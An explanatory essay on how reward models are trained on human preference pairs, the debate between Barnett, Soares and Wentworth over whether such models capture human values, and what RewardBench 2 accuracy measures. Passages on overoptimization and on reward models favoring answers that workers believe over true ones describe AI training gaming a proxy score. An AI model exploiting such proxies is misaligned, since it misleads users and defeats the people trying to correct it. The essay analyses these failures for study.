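# What reward models show about how well AI systems have learned human preferences

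## How reward models learn from human choices

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers train it on records of people choosing between responses, so that it scores the preferred responses higher than the rejected ones. AI companies use reward models to train chat assistants because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People can usually pick the more tactful of two emails, for example, even if they can't define what makes an email tactful.

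*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed reward modeling as a way to get AI systems to behave as their users intend. A reward model learns from the user's feedback what to achieve, and a separate system is trained to achieve it. The plan assumes that a network can learn people's intentions from data accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Evidence about reward models bears mostly on the first assumption. Leike and colleagues deliberately set aside whose preferences should count and how to combine them.

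### Collecting the choices

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response someone preferred. Usually, a language model that already follows instructions writes both responses, and a paid worker picks one. Many interfaces also ask how strongly the worker prefers it, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), most developers discard this rating and keep only which response was preferred. Meta used the ratings to train Llama 2 but dropped them for Llama 3. Workers can also rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI experimented with rankings of four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

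The "chosen" label means only that a response was preferred to the alternative, and Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often not correct. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and one response answers "Sydney" politely while the other answers "Sydney" rudely. If the worker picks the polite one, the pair provides useful information about the preference for politeness, but none about the correct answer, Canberra.

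Not every label comes from a person. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, that rankings also come from automatic checks against a known answer and from judgments by other language models. A network trained on those labels learns to reproduce a program's output, so it reflects human preference only as well as the program does.

### From choices to scores

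To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of someone preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

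If the first response scores 2 and the second scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that the first is preferred. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Training then looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. In practice the computer minimizes the average, over all pairs, of the loss

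$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Take the scores of 2 and 1 again. If the worker chose the response scoring 2, the loss is 0.31; if the worker chose the other, it is 1.31. The strength of the correction on each pair is proportional to the probability that the network gave to the choice the worker did not make, so the surprising label (0.73) moves the scores almost three times as hard as the expected one (0.27). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which is a fair summary. Logistic regression is the standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome.

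The gap between two responses' scores reflects how predictably workers choose one over the other, but does not directly measure how much the choice matters. If 73 of 100 workers choose the first response, the best-fitting gap is about 1. A missing comma that every worker notices can produce a larger gap than a serious question on which workers split evenly, where the gap is near zero.

The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 100 to the scores of both responses leaves every probability the same. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that two reward functions imply the same preferences between responses if their difference depends only on the prompt. The training data never compares answers to different prompts, so the reward model learns only score differences within a prompt. If it gives a soup recipe 5 and a piece of legal advice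 2, the recipe is not necessarily the better answer, and neither is necessarily good. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero, but this is a convention.

The formula is useful because it gives a simple loss, and using it doesn't require believing that human values really are numbers. It has known limits. For instance, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that it cannot reproduce circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

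### Where the representation comes from

A language model computes the score $r(x,y)$. Developers almost never train a reward model from scratch. They start with a network that has already learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and usually one that has also been trained to follow instructions.

The computation runs as follows. Software cuts the prompt and response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the network. At each token the network computes a list of several thousand numbers, a vector, that depends on all the text up to that point. The vector at the final token therefore depends on the whole prompt and the whole response. This vector is the representation, written $h(x,y)$. A small final layer, the score head, turns it into one number, most often by a weighted sum:

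$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b.$$

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a typical large-scale method. It adds a linear predictor to the last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion weights, and trains the resulting model with the Bradley–Terry loss. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) does much the same with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, applying the predictor to the representation of the token that marks the end of the response.

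A comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so the constant $b$ cancels, leaving $w \cdot (h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2))$. A difference between two responses can fail to affect the score for two reasons. The network may map both responses to nearly the same vector, so no score head could distinguish them. Or the vectors may differ, but only in a direction to which the head gives no weight.

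Training on preference pairs generally adjusts the language model's weights along with the head, but only lightly. The usual practice is a single pass over the pairs with small steps, because the model may memorize them if it sees them repeatedly. One of the public datasets that Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) use for training in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* holds about 77,000 pairs, whereas the text for pretraining a large model runs to trillions of words. The network acquires most of its ability to register grammar, medicine, sarcasm or courtesy during pretraining, and the preference labels mainly settle how those things count towards the score. "Most" is inferred from the relative size of the two stages, not measured, but the inheritance itself is not in doubt, and Christian and colleagues take it as their starting point. A reward model's success is therefore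 evidence about the underlying language model as well as about what 77,000 comparisons can teach.

### Putting the score to use

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The language model's weights do not change. The scores have no fixed zero point, but this doesn't matter here because they are only compared between responses to the same prompt. Rejection sampling also selects the highest-scoring responses, then trains the language model on them. Lambert gives the usual range as 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

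Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model itself. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Then the cycle repeats with the adjusted model, many thousands of times. Developers do not let the score rule alone. They maximize

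$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before RLHF began, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from that copy. The second term is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the responses the new model writes. If the new model is about 148 times as likely as the old one to write a certain response, the logarithm is 5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ that response loses half a point of reward.

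The penalty preserves variety. Without it, the ideal solution puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods. The penalty also keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. This matters because, with enough optimization, the score can keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

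The best possible solution to the penalized problem has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. RLHF, on this ideal picture, reweights what the old model would have written. With $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of score multiplies a response's odds against a rival by about 7.4.

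### Rewards without a score head

Rafailov and colleagues ran that last formula backwards. If a reward function determines the best language model, then a language model also determines the reward function for which it would be best:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to it are compared. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore puts the log ratio into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Suppose that after training the model is 7.4 times as likely as the reference copy to write the chosen response, and 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The logarithms of these ratios are 2 and −1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and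 −0.1, and the implied probability of the recorded choice is 57%.

The implicit reward obeys the same preference formula as an explicit reward model. However, researchers can test an explicit reward model separately from the assistant it helps to train, whereas in DPO the same weights produce both the score and the behavior. The DPO score is also a ratio of two probabilities, and Raheja and Pochhi warn that it is poorly calibrated for responses the reference model would almost never write. Christian and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, any two language models define an implicit reward, which is the reward that would turn the first model into the second. An implicit reward can therefore exist even if a model has learned nothing from people's choices.

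A third method, which requires no preference training, is to prompt an ordinary language model to act as a judge. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt that instructs the model to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, disregard the order and length of the two answers, explain its reasoning briefly, and then name a winner or declare a tie. Malik and colleagues prompt judges either to pick the best of four responses or to rate each one alone. Some developers also train the judge to write a critique first and base its score on that critique; *HelpSteer3-Preference* calls the result a generative reward model. A prompted judge's verdict shows how a language model applies written criteria. The verdict may agree closely with what people choose, but the judge has not been fitted to their choices, and its explanation may not be what produced the verdict.

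The term "reward model" also covers networks that estimate whether the answer to a mathematical problem, or each step towards it, is correct. These networks learn from labels of correctness, so they have little to do with what people want.

### Predicting a choice and understanding it

Suppose someone asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together. Workers choose a response that correctly warns of an interaction in three clear paragraphs over one that wrongly says in one line that there is no problem.

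A reward model predicts this choice if it scores the warning higher. It could do this by scoring longer responses higher, without representing anything about medicine. To represent the reason for the choice, the network would need an internal vector that differs depending on whether the warning is true. For that reason to affect the score, the score would have to depend on that difference. A model that met both requirements would still score the true warning higher if it were the shorter response. A network can also meet only the first requirement, representing that a claim is false while its score doesn't depend on that information.

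Even if a reward model has learned a preference, the assistant may not act on it. Leike and colleagues therefore distinguish the alignment of the reward model from the alignment of the system it trains. Best-of-N cannot return a good warning if none of the N responses contains one, even if the reward model would have scored it highly. Having the relevant knowledge also doesn't guarantee that the assistant will act on the preference. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers want a language model to learn about a misconception that half of all people believe, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

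The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on a network's predictions. Two networks that assign the same score gap to the medicine pair have the same loss on it, even if one bases its scores on pharmacology and the other on the length of the answers.

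## What reward models are supposed to settle about human values

Even before reward models existed, people debated whether an AI system could learn human values accurately enough to be relied on. Reward models seem to test this directly, because they are supposed to give better responses higher scores. Some people conclude from their successes that human values are fairly easy to learn, while others conclude from their failures that something important is missing.

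Either conclusion rests on several premises, and people who accept one of them often reject the next:

1. A network that predicts human writing well represents the distinctions people draw between good and bad outcomes.
2. Developers can turn this representation into an explicit function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person judges them.
3. The function stays accurate when a capable system searches for whatever scores highest.
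4. The choices that developers use to fit the function are an adequate stand-in for what people value.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 essay by Matthew Barnett on the forum LessWrong, makes a much-debated argument from success. Barnett addressed it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. For years they had stressed how much a simple statement of a goal leaves out. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, someone wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. The wisher also cares about her health and many other things he would never think to list.

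Barnett thinks the problem behind the parable is how to specify a function that separates valuable outcomes from the rest about as well as an ordinary person would. He reads MIRI's writings as saying that this would be hard. But GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant, even when their wording was slightly off. People could ask it whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem was easier than MIRI had portrayed it.

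Barnett's claim falls between saying that AIs understand human values and saying that they care about them. He does not attribute to MIRI the view that AIs would fail to understand human values, and he does not say that GPT-4 cares about them. A system that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent, so nobody could use it as a specification, whereas anyone can query a function. Readers misunderstood him, and a year later he conceded that his wording had been careless. He restated a main idea in terms of behavior, saying that theorists around 2015 expected a general AI to pursue a subtly flawed goal to its literal extreme, and that language models mostly don't do that.

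A reward model is closer than a chatbot to the function Barnett described because its output is already a number that developers optimize. It is further off in another way, because its scores can be compared only between responses to the same prompt and so cannot give the value of an arbitrary outcome.

Soares replied in the comments that the hard part was singling out concepts that are still worth pursuing when a powerful system optimizes for them, and that answering any number of ethical dilemmas at a human level would not achieve this. Working out that you should call an ambulance when a friend is in labor and your car has a flat tire, he said, was never the hard part. Barnett thought this underestimated GPT-4, which seemed to him aware of much subtler points of morality. He said that if ordinary people can single out the concepts Soares described, GPT-4 nearly can too. He asked Soares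 to name something people can do that models will still be unable to do by, say, 2028.

Soares answered that people can't do it directly either, though sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, for instance by instructing a system to work out what humanity would want after long reflection. He thought an instruction that pointed to a language model's picture of human reflection would be riskier, because small flaws in that picture would compound into very different conclusions. He predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990, if asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not come up with an indirect proposal of this kind. He said this test bears only tangentially on the ability in question.

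Yudkowsky's objection applies more directly to reward models. He wrote that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human will give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. He thought the hard part was shaping what a system prefers. Predicting thumbs-ups is almost exactly what a reward model does, so a very accurate one would show him little he had not already granted. Another commenter pointed out that the timing still matters, because language models acquired much of this ability long before superintelligence, while people can still study them and use them in alignment work.

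Barnett and Soares disagree mainly about the standard the function must meet. Barnett wants it to reflect human values as well as an ordinary person's judgment does, and tests of pairwise accuracy are relevant to that. Soares wants it to keep reflecting those values when a system optimizes for it. Only experiments with optimization can address that, and they involve systems much weaker than the ones he has in mind.

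### Would training find the values or the proxy?

Barnett argued from GPT-4's behavior. Three years earlier, in *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth had asked why a network would contain a usable representation of values and whether training would use it.

Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, imagines simulating every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they do, so in a sense it would contain their values. But nobody could point to the values in it without a rule for reading them off the molecules, and predictive power alone doesn't supply such a rule. Finding the trees in a molecular simulation of a forest poses the same problem. Yet when researchers look inside neural networks that have learned to predict images, they often find a single neuron, or a direction in the space of a few neurons, that responds to trees.

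Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarizes the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no detectable difference at a distance, because noise hides their effects. A network with limited capacity therefore predicts better if it computes the summary and ignores the rest. He thinks "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems, including neural networks, would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

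In the simplest case for a reward model, the network's representation would contain a direction $v$ such that $v \cdot h(x,y)$ tracks how good the response is. A score head would then need only a few labels to learn $w = v$. But Wentworth thinks any data about what people want is at best a proxy for what they value. A preference label records which response a worker clicked, and some other direction may predict the clicks better than $v$ does.

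He hopes the labels are too noisy to reveal the difference. Suppose that scoring responses by their real quality predicts 70% of workers' choices, and that scoring them by quality plus length predicts 74%, because the workers have a slight bias toward long answers. With 50 pairs, the sampling error on a measured accuracy is around 6 percentage points, which is too large to tell the two rules apart, so training may settle on quality because the network already represents it simply. With 77,000 pairs, the error is below 0.2 points, and the rule that includes length clearly fits the labels better. Past a certain point, more labels of the same kind would make this reward model better at predicting workers' choices but worse at measuring quality.

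The data has to be good enough to point to values but bad enough to hide how it was collected, and Wentworth says that no data may meet both conditions. He expects most objectives that people use to be so far from real values that even a little data would reveal the difference. If a network does represent values simply, he puts the chance that training selects them at 10–20%. He gives the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. These lower estimates are easy to forget when citing the essay's optimistic 70%. They are one person's guesses, not measurements, but they are still worth knowing because the procedure he imagined in 2020, a large predictor followed by light training on human feedback, closely resembles how developers now build reward models.

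Natural abstraction may also help reward models less than it helps other predictors. A network that predicts the world does better by representing the world's structure, whereas a reward model does better by representing the reward signal, which reflects the people and procedures that produced it. If workers compare a true response with a false one in 100 pairs, they might notice the falsehood in 90 and fall for it in 10. A score based on truth would then predict 90 of the labels, while a score based on what workers will believe can predict all 100. A good predictor of human text probably represents both truth and belief, since it needs some idea of what people believe to predict what they write next. Natural abstraction therefore doesn't favor truth here, and the training loss favors the score based on belief because it predicts more of the labels.

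The objection is strongest against a reward predictor trained from scratch. Reward models start from a network that already predicts text, and light training tends to reuse the concepts that network has already learned. This makes human concepts more likely to affect the score, but it doesn't determine which ones will.

Whether AI systems have those concepts at all is also disputed. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) guessed that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about natural abstraction, and put 10–20% on Yudkowsky being basically right. A commenter who is evidently Yudkowsky replied that he expects AI systems to share some human concepts about the physical world, such as electrons, but fewer as concepts become more reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One of his examples is "easy to understand", since what is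 easy depends on who is trying. On this view, human values are full of such concepts. Another commenter answered that a system that has to predict people needs to model their minds anyway, including their reflective concepts. This seems a strong answer for language models, which have to predict people, but it leaves open how accurate their versions of these concepts are. The commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky also guessed that more of the disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at any chosen concept. Wentworth responded that he doesn't expect current training methods to do that either.

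### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Barnett and Wentworth both leave open what human values are. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is a mistake and that preferences are the wrong place to start. Their criticism amounts to a case for a structural theory of preferences, which would explain what preferences are about, how they conflict, and how they change when people reflect.

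Economists and AI researchers use "preference" to mean an ordering of two options, which contains no information about why someone ranks them that way. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot, using concepts such as honesty, health or humor that both describe and evaluate. A system that learns only the orderings is therefore unlikely to extend them to new cases in ways that people would endorse. For example, someone who prefers a blunt review of her essay to a flattering one may value honesty, or she may be short of time. The recorded preference is the same either way, but a long, honest review would please her if she values honesty and annoy her if she is short of time.

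The authors also cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which has a simple version in the formulas used for reward models. A common generalization of the Bradley–Terry model adds a number $\beta$ for how reliably people choose what they prefer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(y_1) - r(y_2))\big).$$

Reversing the sign of every score and of $\beta$ leaves each probability unchanged. The same choices therefore fit both a person who tends to pick what she likes and a person with the opposite tastes who tends to pick what she dislikes. The second explanation is implausible, but the choices alone can't rule it out. That requires an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want, which reward modeling makes by fixing $\beta$ at 1.

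Another criticism is that a single score can't express some judgments about value. One of the paper's examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a materially secure country without political freedom. Some people think that neither option is better, but also that the two aren't equally good. If both options had the same score, a trivial improvement to one of them, such as a slightly better apartment, should make it the better choice, but for many people it would not.

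Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately under each relevant concept, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as the context allows, and then decides. A reward model compresses all of this into one output. The labels also tend to answer a narrow question, such as how well a response follows the instructions, and the researchers expect models trained on them to guide behavior in that context and not much beyond it.

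They concede that scalar rewards suit narrow decisions in which people readily trade one consideration against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. They also accept that language models, by imitating human text, may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts. So they can agree with much of what Barnett says about language models' knowledge and still deny that fitting a score to people's choices is the right way to use it.

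A review of the literature suggests that few researchers address what reward models are supposed to settle about human values. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a team from Google and several other institutions read 94 influential papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% rely on some form of utility maximization. In 91% of the papers, the researchers don't say which group's values they mean. An exception is OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which the researchers acknowledge that their method aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's labelers and researchers.

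The percentages need some caution. The reviewers collected papers that cite at least one of four works on preference training, so a high share were likely from the start to rely on preferences. The reviewers also say the 87% is unsurprising because reward modeling involves utility maximization. Pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but their average kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22. It is probably safe to say that most of these papers don't define values, but not to rely on the exact figure.

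It also doesn't follow that reward models need a definition of human values. People have trained networks to recognize cats without defining "cat", and Barnett's argument suggests that values might be similar. I think the best reply starts with how the labels can be checked. Anyone can check a cat label by looking at the picture. But if workers consistently prefer the wrong kind of answer, you can't tell from their choices alone, and deciding that they were wrong requires some view of what their choices were supposed to reflect. Whether that view has to be a full theory, or whether common sense and a few expert opinions are enough, depends on which failures occur.

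### Five explanations of a failure

When a reward model scores the worse of two responses higher, at least five things may have gone wrong. Several can happen at once, but they produce different results in experiments.

The most ordinary explanation for a reward model's mistake is too little data. The network can represent the relevant difference, the labels reflect it and a single score can express it, but the training set contains too few examples. For instance, a reward model might prefer an answer that gives an outdated notice period because only a dozen training pairs concern tenancy law. More pairs on the topic, labelled by similar workers answering the same question, would fix this. Researchers can check for a shortage by training on larger and larger samples. If accuracy keeps climbing, the model was short of data. If it levels off well below the rate at which workers agree with each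 other, something else is wrong. The added data must be of the same kind, because pairs designed to correct some other fault may also raise accuracy, and that improvement wouldn't show that the model had been short of data.

A lost distinction is a difference between responses that the network no longer represents by the time it computes a score. For example, the network might give nearly the same vector to two long recipes for canning beans at home that differ only in processing time, one safe and one dangerous. Researchers look for lost distinctions with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a feature in a frozen network's vectors. If probes can't tell the safe recipes from the unsafe ones, the network has probably lost the distinction. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, because the information may be there in a form that the probe is too simple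 to detect. It is best to probe before collecting more preference pairs, because further training can change the whole network and restore a missing distinction.

With wrong weighting, the vector contains the difference, but the score gives it too much or too little weight. In the question about two medicines, the true warning might instead be the shorter answer. Suppose the representation has just two numbers, the first 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and the second the answer's length in hundreds of words. The true answer has 50 words and the vector $(1, 0.5)$; the false one has 200 words and the vector $(0, 2)$. Weights of $(0.2, 1)$ give the true answer 0.7 and the false one 2.0. Weights of $(3, 0.1)$ give them 3.05 and 0.2. A probe would detect whether the answer is true equally easily in both cases. So if a probe succeeds but the score hardly changes when researchers change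 only whether an answer is true, the weighting is wrong. More pairs of the same kind won't help if the true answer is nearly always the longer one, but pairs in which the true answer is shorter should.

Sometimes no choice of weights would let a reward model reproduce a person's preferences, because it gives each response only one number. Someone might prefer restaurant A to B for its prices, B to C for its food, and C to A because it is closer to home. No single score per restaurant can reproduce all three choices. One such cycle is weak evidence of this problem, because a person who has no preference among three options and chooses at random will produce a cycle in two of the eight possible results. But if cycles recur when the same people answer again, at rates that chance can't explain, then one number per response cannot reproduce their choices, however much data the model has or however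 good its representation is.

The remaining explanation is a wrong target, meaning that the reward model predicts the labels correctly but the labels themselves are flawed. Workers might prefer a confident investment tip to a cautious answer that explains the risks. A reward model that learns this preference will do well on new labels from the same workers, so an ordinary accuracy test won't detect the problem. It shows up when people with more time, expertise or access to sources regularly reverse the workers' choices, and the reward model's scores still match the workers' choices. Experts may differ from workers in taste as well as knowledge, though, so a cleaner test is to give the original workers the fact they were missing and ask them to choose again.

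### Which explanations imply missing structure

No one thinks that too little data implies missing structure. Barnett treated GPT-4's remaining faults in moral judgment as ordinary ones, expecting models that arrived soon after it to fix almost all of them.

A lost distinction means that the network's representation lacks something that matters to people. Whether this counts against Wentworth's 70% estimate depends on the network. A small model may lack the capacity to track canning times. If strong language models, which predict human writing very well, turned out to lack distinctions that people constantly rely on, his estimate would look too high, and the view that AI concepts diverge from human ones would look more plausible.

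A reward model that weights human values wrongly still represents them, but Barnett, Wentworth and Soares disagree about how reassuring this is. Barnett thinks one badly fitted reward function is not a deep problem if the underlying language model gives sensible answers when asked directly. Wentworth expects this outcome when training fits a proxy closely. Soares thinks the hard part was always singling out the right concept, so its presence somewhere in the network would not reassure him much.

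Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would say that a model with too narrow an output is missing structure, and the formalism supports them on this point. The structure is missing from the form of the output, though the network may well represent every consideration behind the choice. Because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores for everyday decisions, stable cycles in people's choices of groceries would surprise them more than gaps in people's choices of where to live.

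People disagree most about cases where developers set the wrong target. Smart et al. and Zhi-Xuan et al. object to treating elicited choices as values, and would count this as missing structure in the task, whatever the network has learned. Soares would agree that a thumbs-up doesn't contain what he means by values. Barnett rejects any standard far above ordinary human judgment, but even by his standard it matters how people would judge if they knew the facts. If workers change their minds once a factual error is corrected, better labels are enough, and no new theory is needed. The problem is harder when people change their minds only after long reflection, or when two people reflect on the same facts and move in opposite directions. Developers would then have to decide which changes of mind count, and collecting more labels would not settle that.

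## What benchmark accuracy measures

Researchers usually look for a reward model's mistakes with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses with the better responses labeled. The reward model scores every response, and its accuracy is how often the labeled response gets the highest score. What counts as a mistake therefore depends on where the labels come from. In the best-known benchmarks, most labels record which response is correct, whether or not anyone preferred it.

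### How RewardBench 2 works

The first *RewardBench*, released in 2024, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The reason one response is better is meant to be subtle but verifiable, such as a bug in a program or a false statement. Several reward models soon scored above 90%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page now lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the top to be distinguished. Malik and colleagues built *RewardBench 2* as a harder successor, and leading models score about 20 points lower on it.

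Part of that drop comes from the format. In five of the six domains, each prompt has four responses, only one of them correct, and the reward model must score the correct one above all three others. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are two responses. If a model scores the correct response above any single wrong one 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it scores the correct response above all three only 73% of the time. The errors aren't actually independent, because a correct response with a low score tends to fall below several wrong ones at once, so the format lowers accuracy by less than this. Still, a 20-point drop doesn't mean that reward models are 20 points worse at comparing two responses.

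The 1,865 prompts are also new, and about 70% of them are previously unpublished questions that real users had asked chatbots. The table lists the six domains. Its last column gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion weights and the highest average in the paper, 84.1.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response correct | How the designers checked | Top model's score |
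|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program, then people | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer | Majority vote among models' answers, then people | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a written policy requires | A language model with rubrics, then people | 96.7 |
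| Focus | 495 | It answers the question that the user asked | People checked the method, not every item | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | It is any one of several right answers | People | 81.2 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

Accuracy also depends on how the designers chose the wrong responses. In the Factuality domain, some contain mistakes that a language model made on its own, and others contain subtle errors that it was prompted to insert. The natural mistakes were harder for reward models to catch. The designers also discarded about 30% of the items because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave different verdicts on which response was accurate. The domain therefore can't show how a reward model handles errors that both judges miss.

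### Why scores differ between domains

Domain scores depend heavily on the training data, so the top model's scores, such as 98.4 for relevance and 66.3 for instructions, may not be a reliable profile of what it has learned. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, varying the starting network, the preference pairs and the training settings. When they started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, and trained on the Tulu collection of preference pairs, the best result was 71.3 on Focus and 74.3 on Factuality. When they trained the same network on the Skywork collection instead, the best result was 93.7 on Focus and 62.9 on Factuality. The 22-point difference in Focus is good evidence that the network could support the distinction Focus tests, and that training on the Tulu pairs didn't make the score depend on it.

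Math scores depend instead on the starting network. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at math for its size, scored 71.6, while one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with ten times as many weights and the same preference data, scored 69.9. A reward model that can't work out whether a proof is valid may miss a distinction that matters to people, but that is a weakness in math and reveals little about how the model represents what people want.

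Scores on precise instruction following have improved with a change of method. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) tests a language-model judge that follows learned rubrics, or lists of written criteria. The judge scores 81.9 in this domain, compared with 64.1 for the Skywork model. Skywork does better on Safety, scoring 96.7 to the judge's 72.4, and the paper notes that Skywork's developers had trained it on a preference dataset made specifically for safety.

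### Current scores

The top average has barely moved. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) report 85.1 for their own system and cite the official leaderboard's 84.1 for the Skywork model. *Skill-RM* (2026), published a month later, also lists 84.1 as the best result among the score-head reward models it compares.

A one-point lead means little, because some domains have so few prompts that the sampling error on the average is about one point. Researchers also run the test differently. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the others to develop its method. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also leaves out Ties, and counts an item as wrong whenever the correct response shares the top score. Malik and colleagues give partial credit in that case,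 which helps judges that rate responses from 1 to 10, because they often give two responses the same score.

The first RewardBench has a more serious problem. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared 31 open reward models and found that as scores on it rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on seven newer benchmarks didn't reliably improve. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Some of that data also overlapped with RewardBench prompts. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the second version of a popular Skywork training set leaves out 4,957 pairs for this reason.

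### Correct responses and preferred responses

Malik and colleagues chose correctness labels because, they argue, labels based on people's or models' preferences make the target depend on someone's subjective taste. Correctness labels make the benchmark more objective, but they also make it less clear how far the benchmark measures preferences.

The system of Weng and colleagues reached a benchmark accuracy of 85.1, although its developers used no human preference labels. It has no score head. Instead, GPT-5 writes a weighted list of criteria for each prompt, and another language model writes small programs to check any hard constraints, such as a word limit. A third model then judges the response against each criterion and gives it an overall mark. The final score combines all of these results. However, the language models inside the system had presumably gone through preference training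 of their own.

RewardBench 2 also leaves out many cases where preferences would be hard to predict. For precise instruction following, it notes that nobody can say in advance whether a poor response that obeys a constraint is better than a good one that breaks it. It avoids the question by having the same language model write all four responses and by dropping constraints that badly hurt the writing. For safety, it excludes categories in which people disagree about how an assistant should behave. The remaining items mostly test whether a reward model's score responds to faults that few people would defend. Even so, in one published example a user asks for instructions to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response is a refusal, although the user might well have chosen the instructions.

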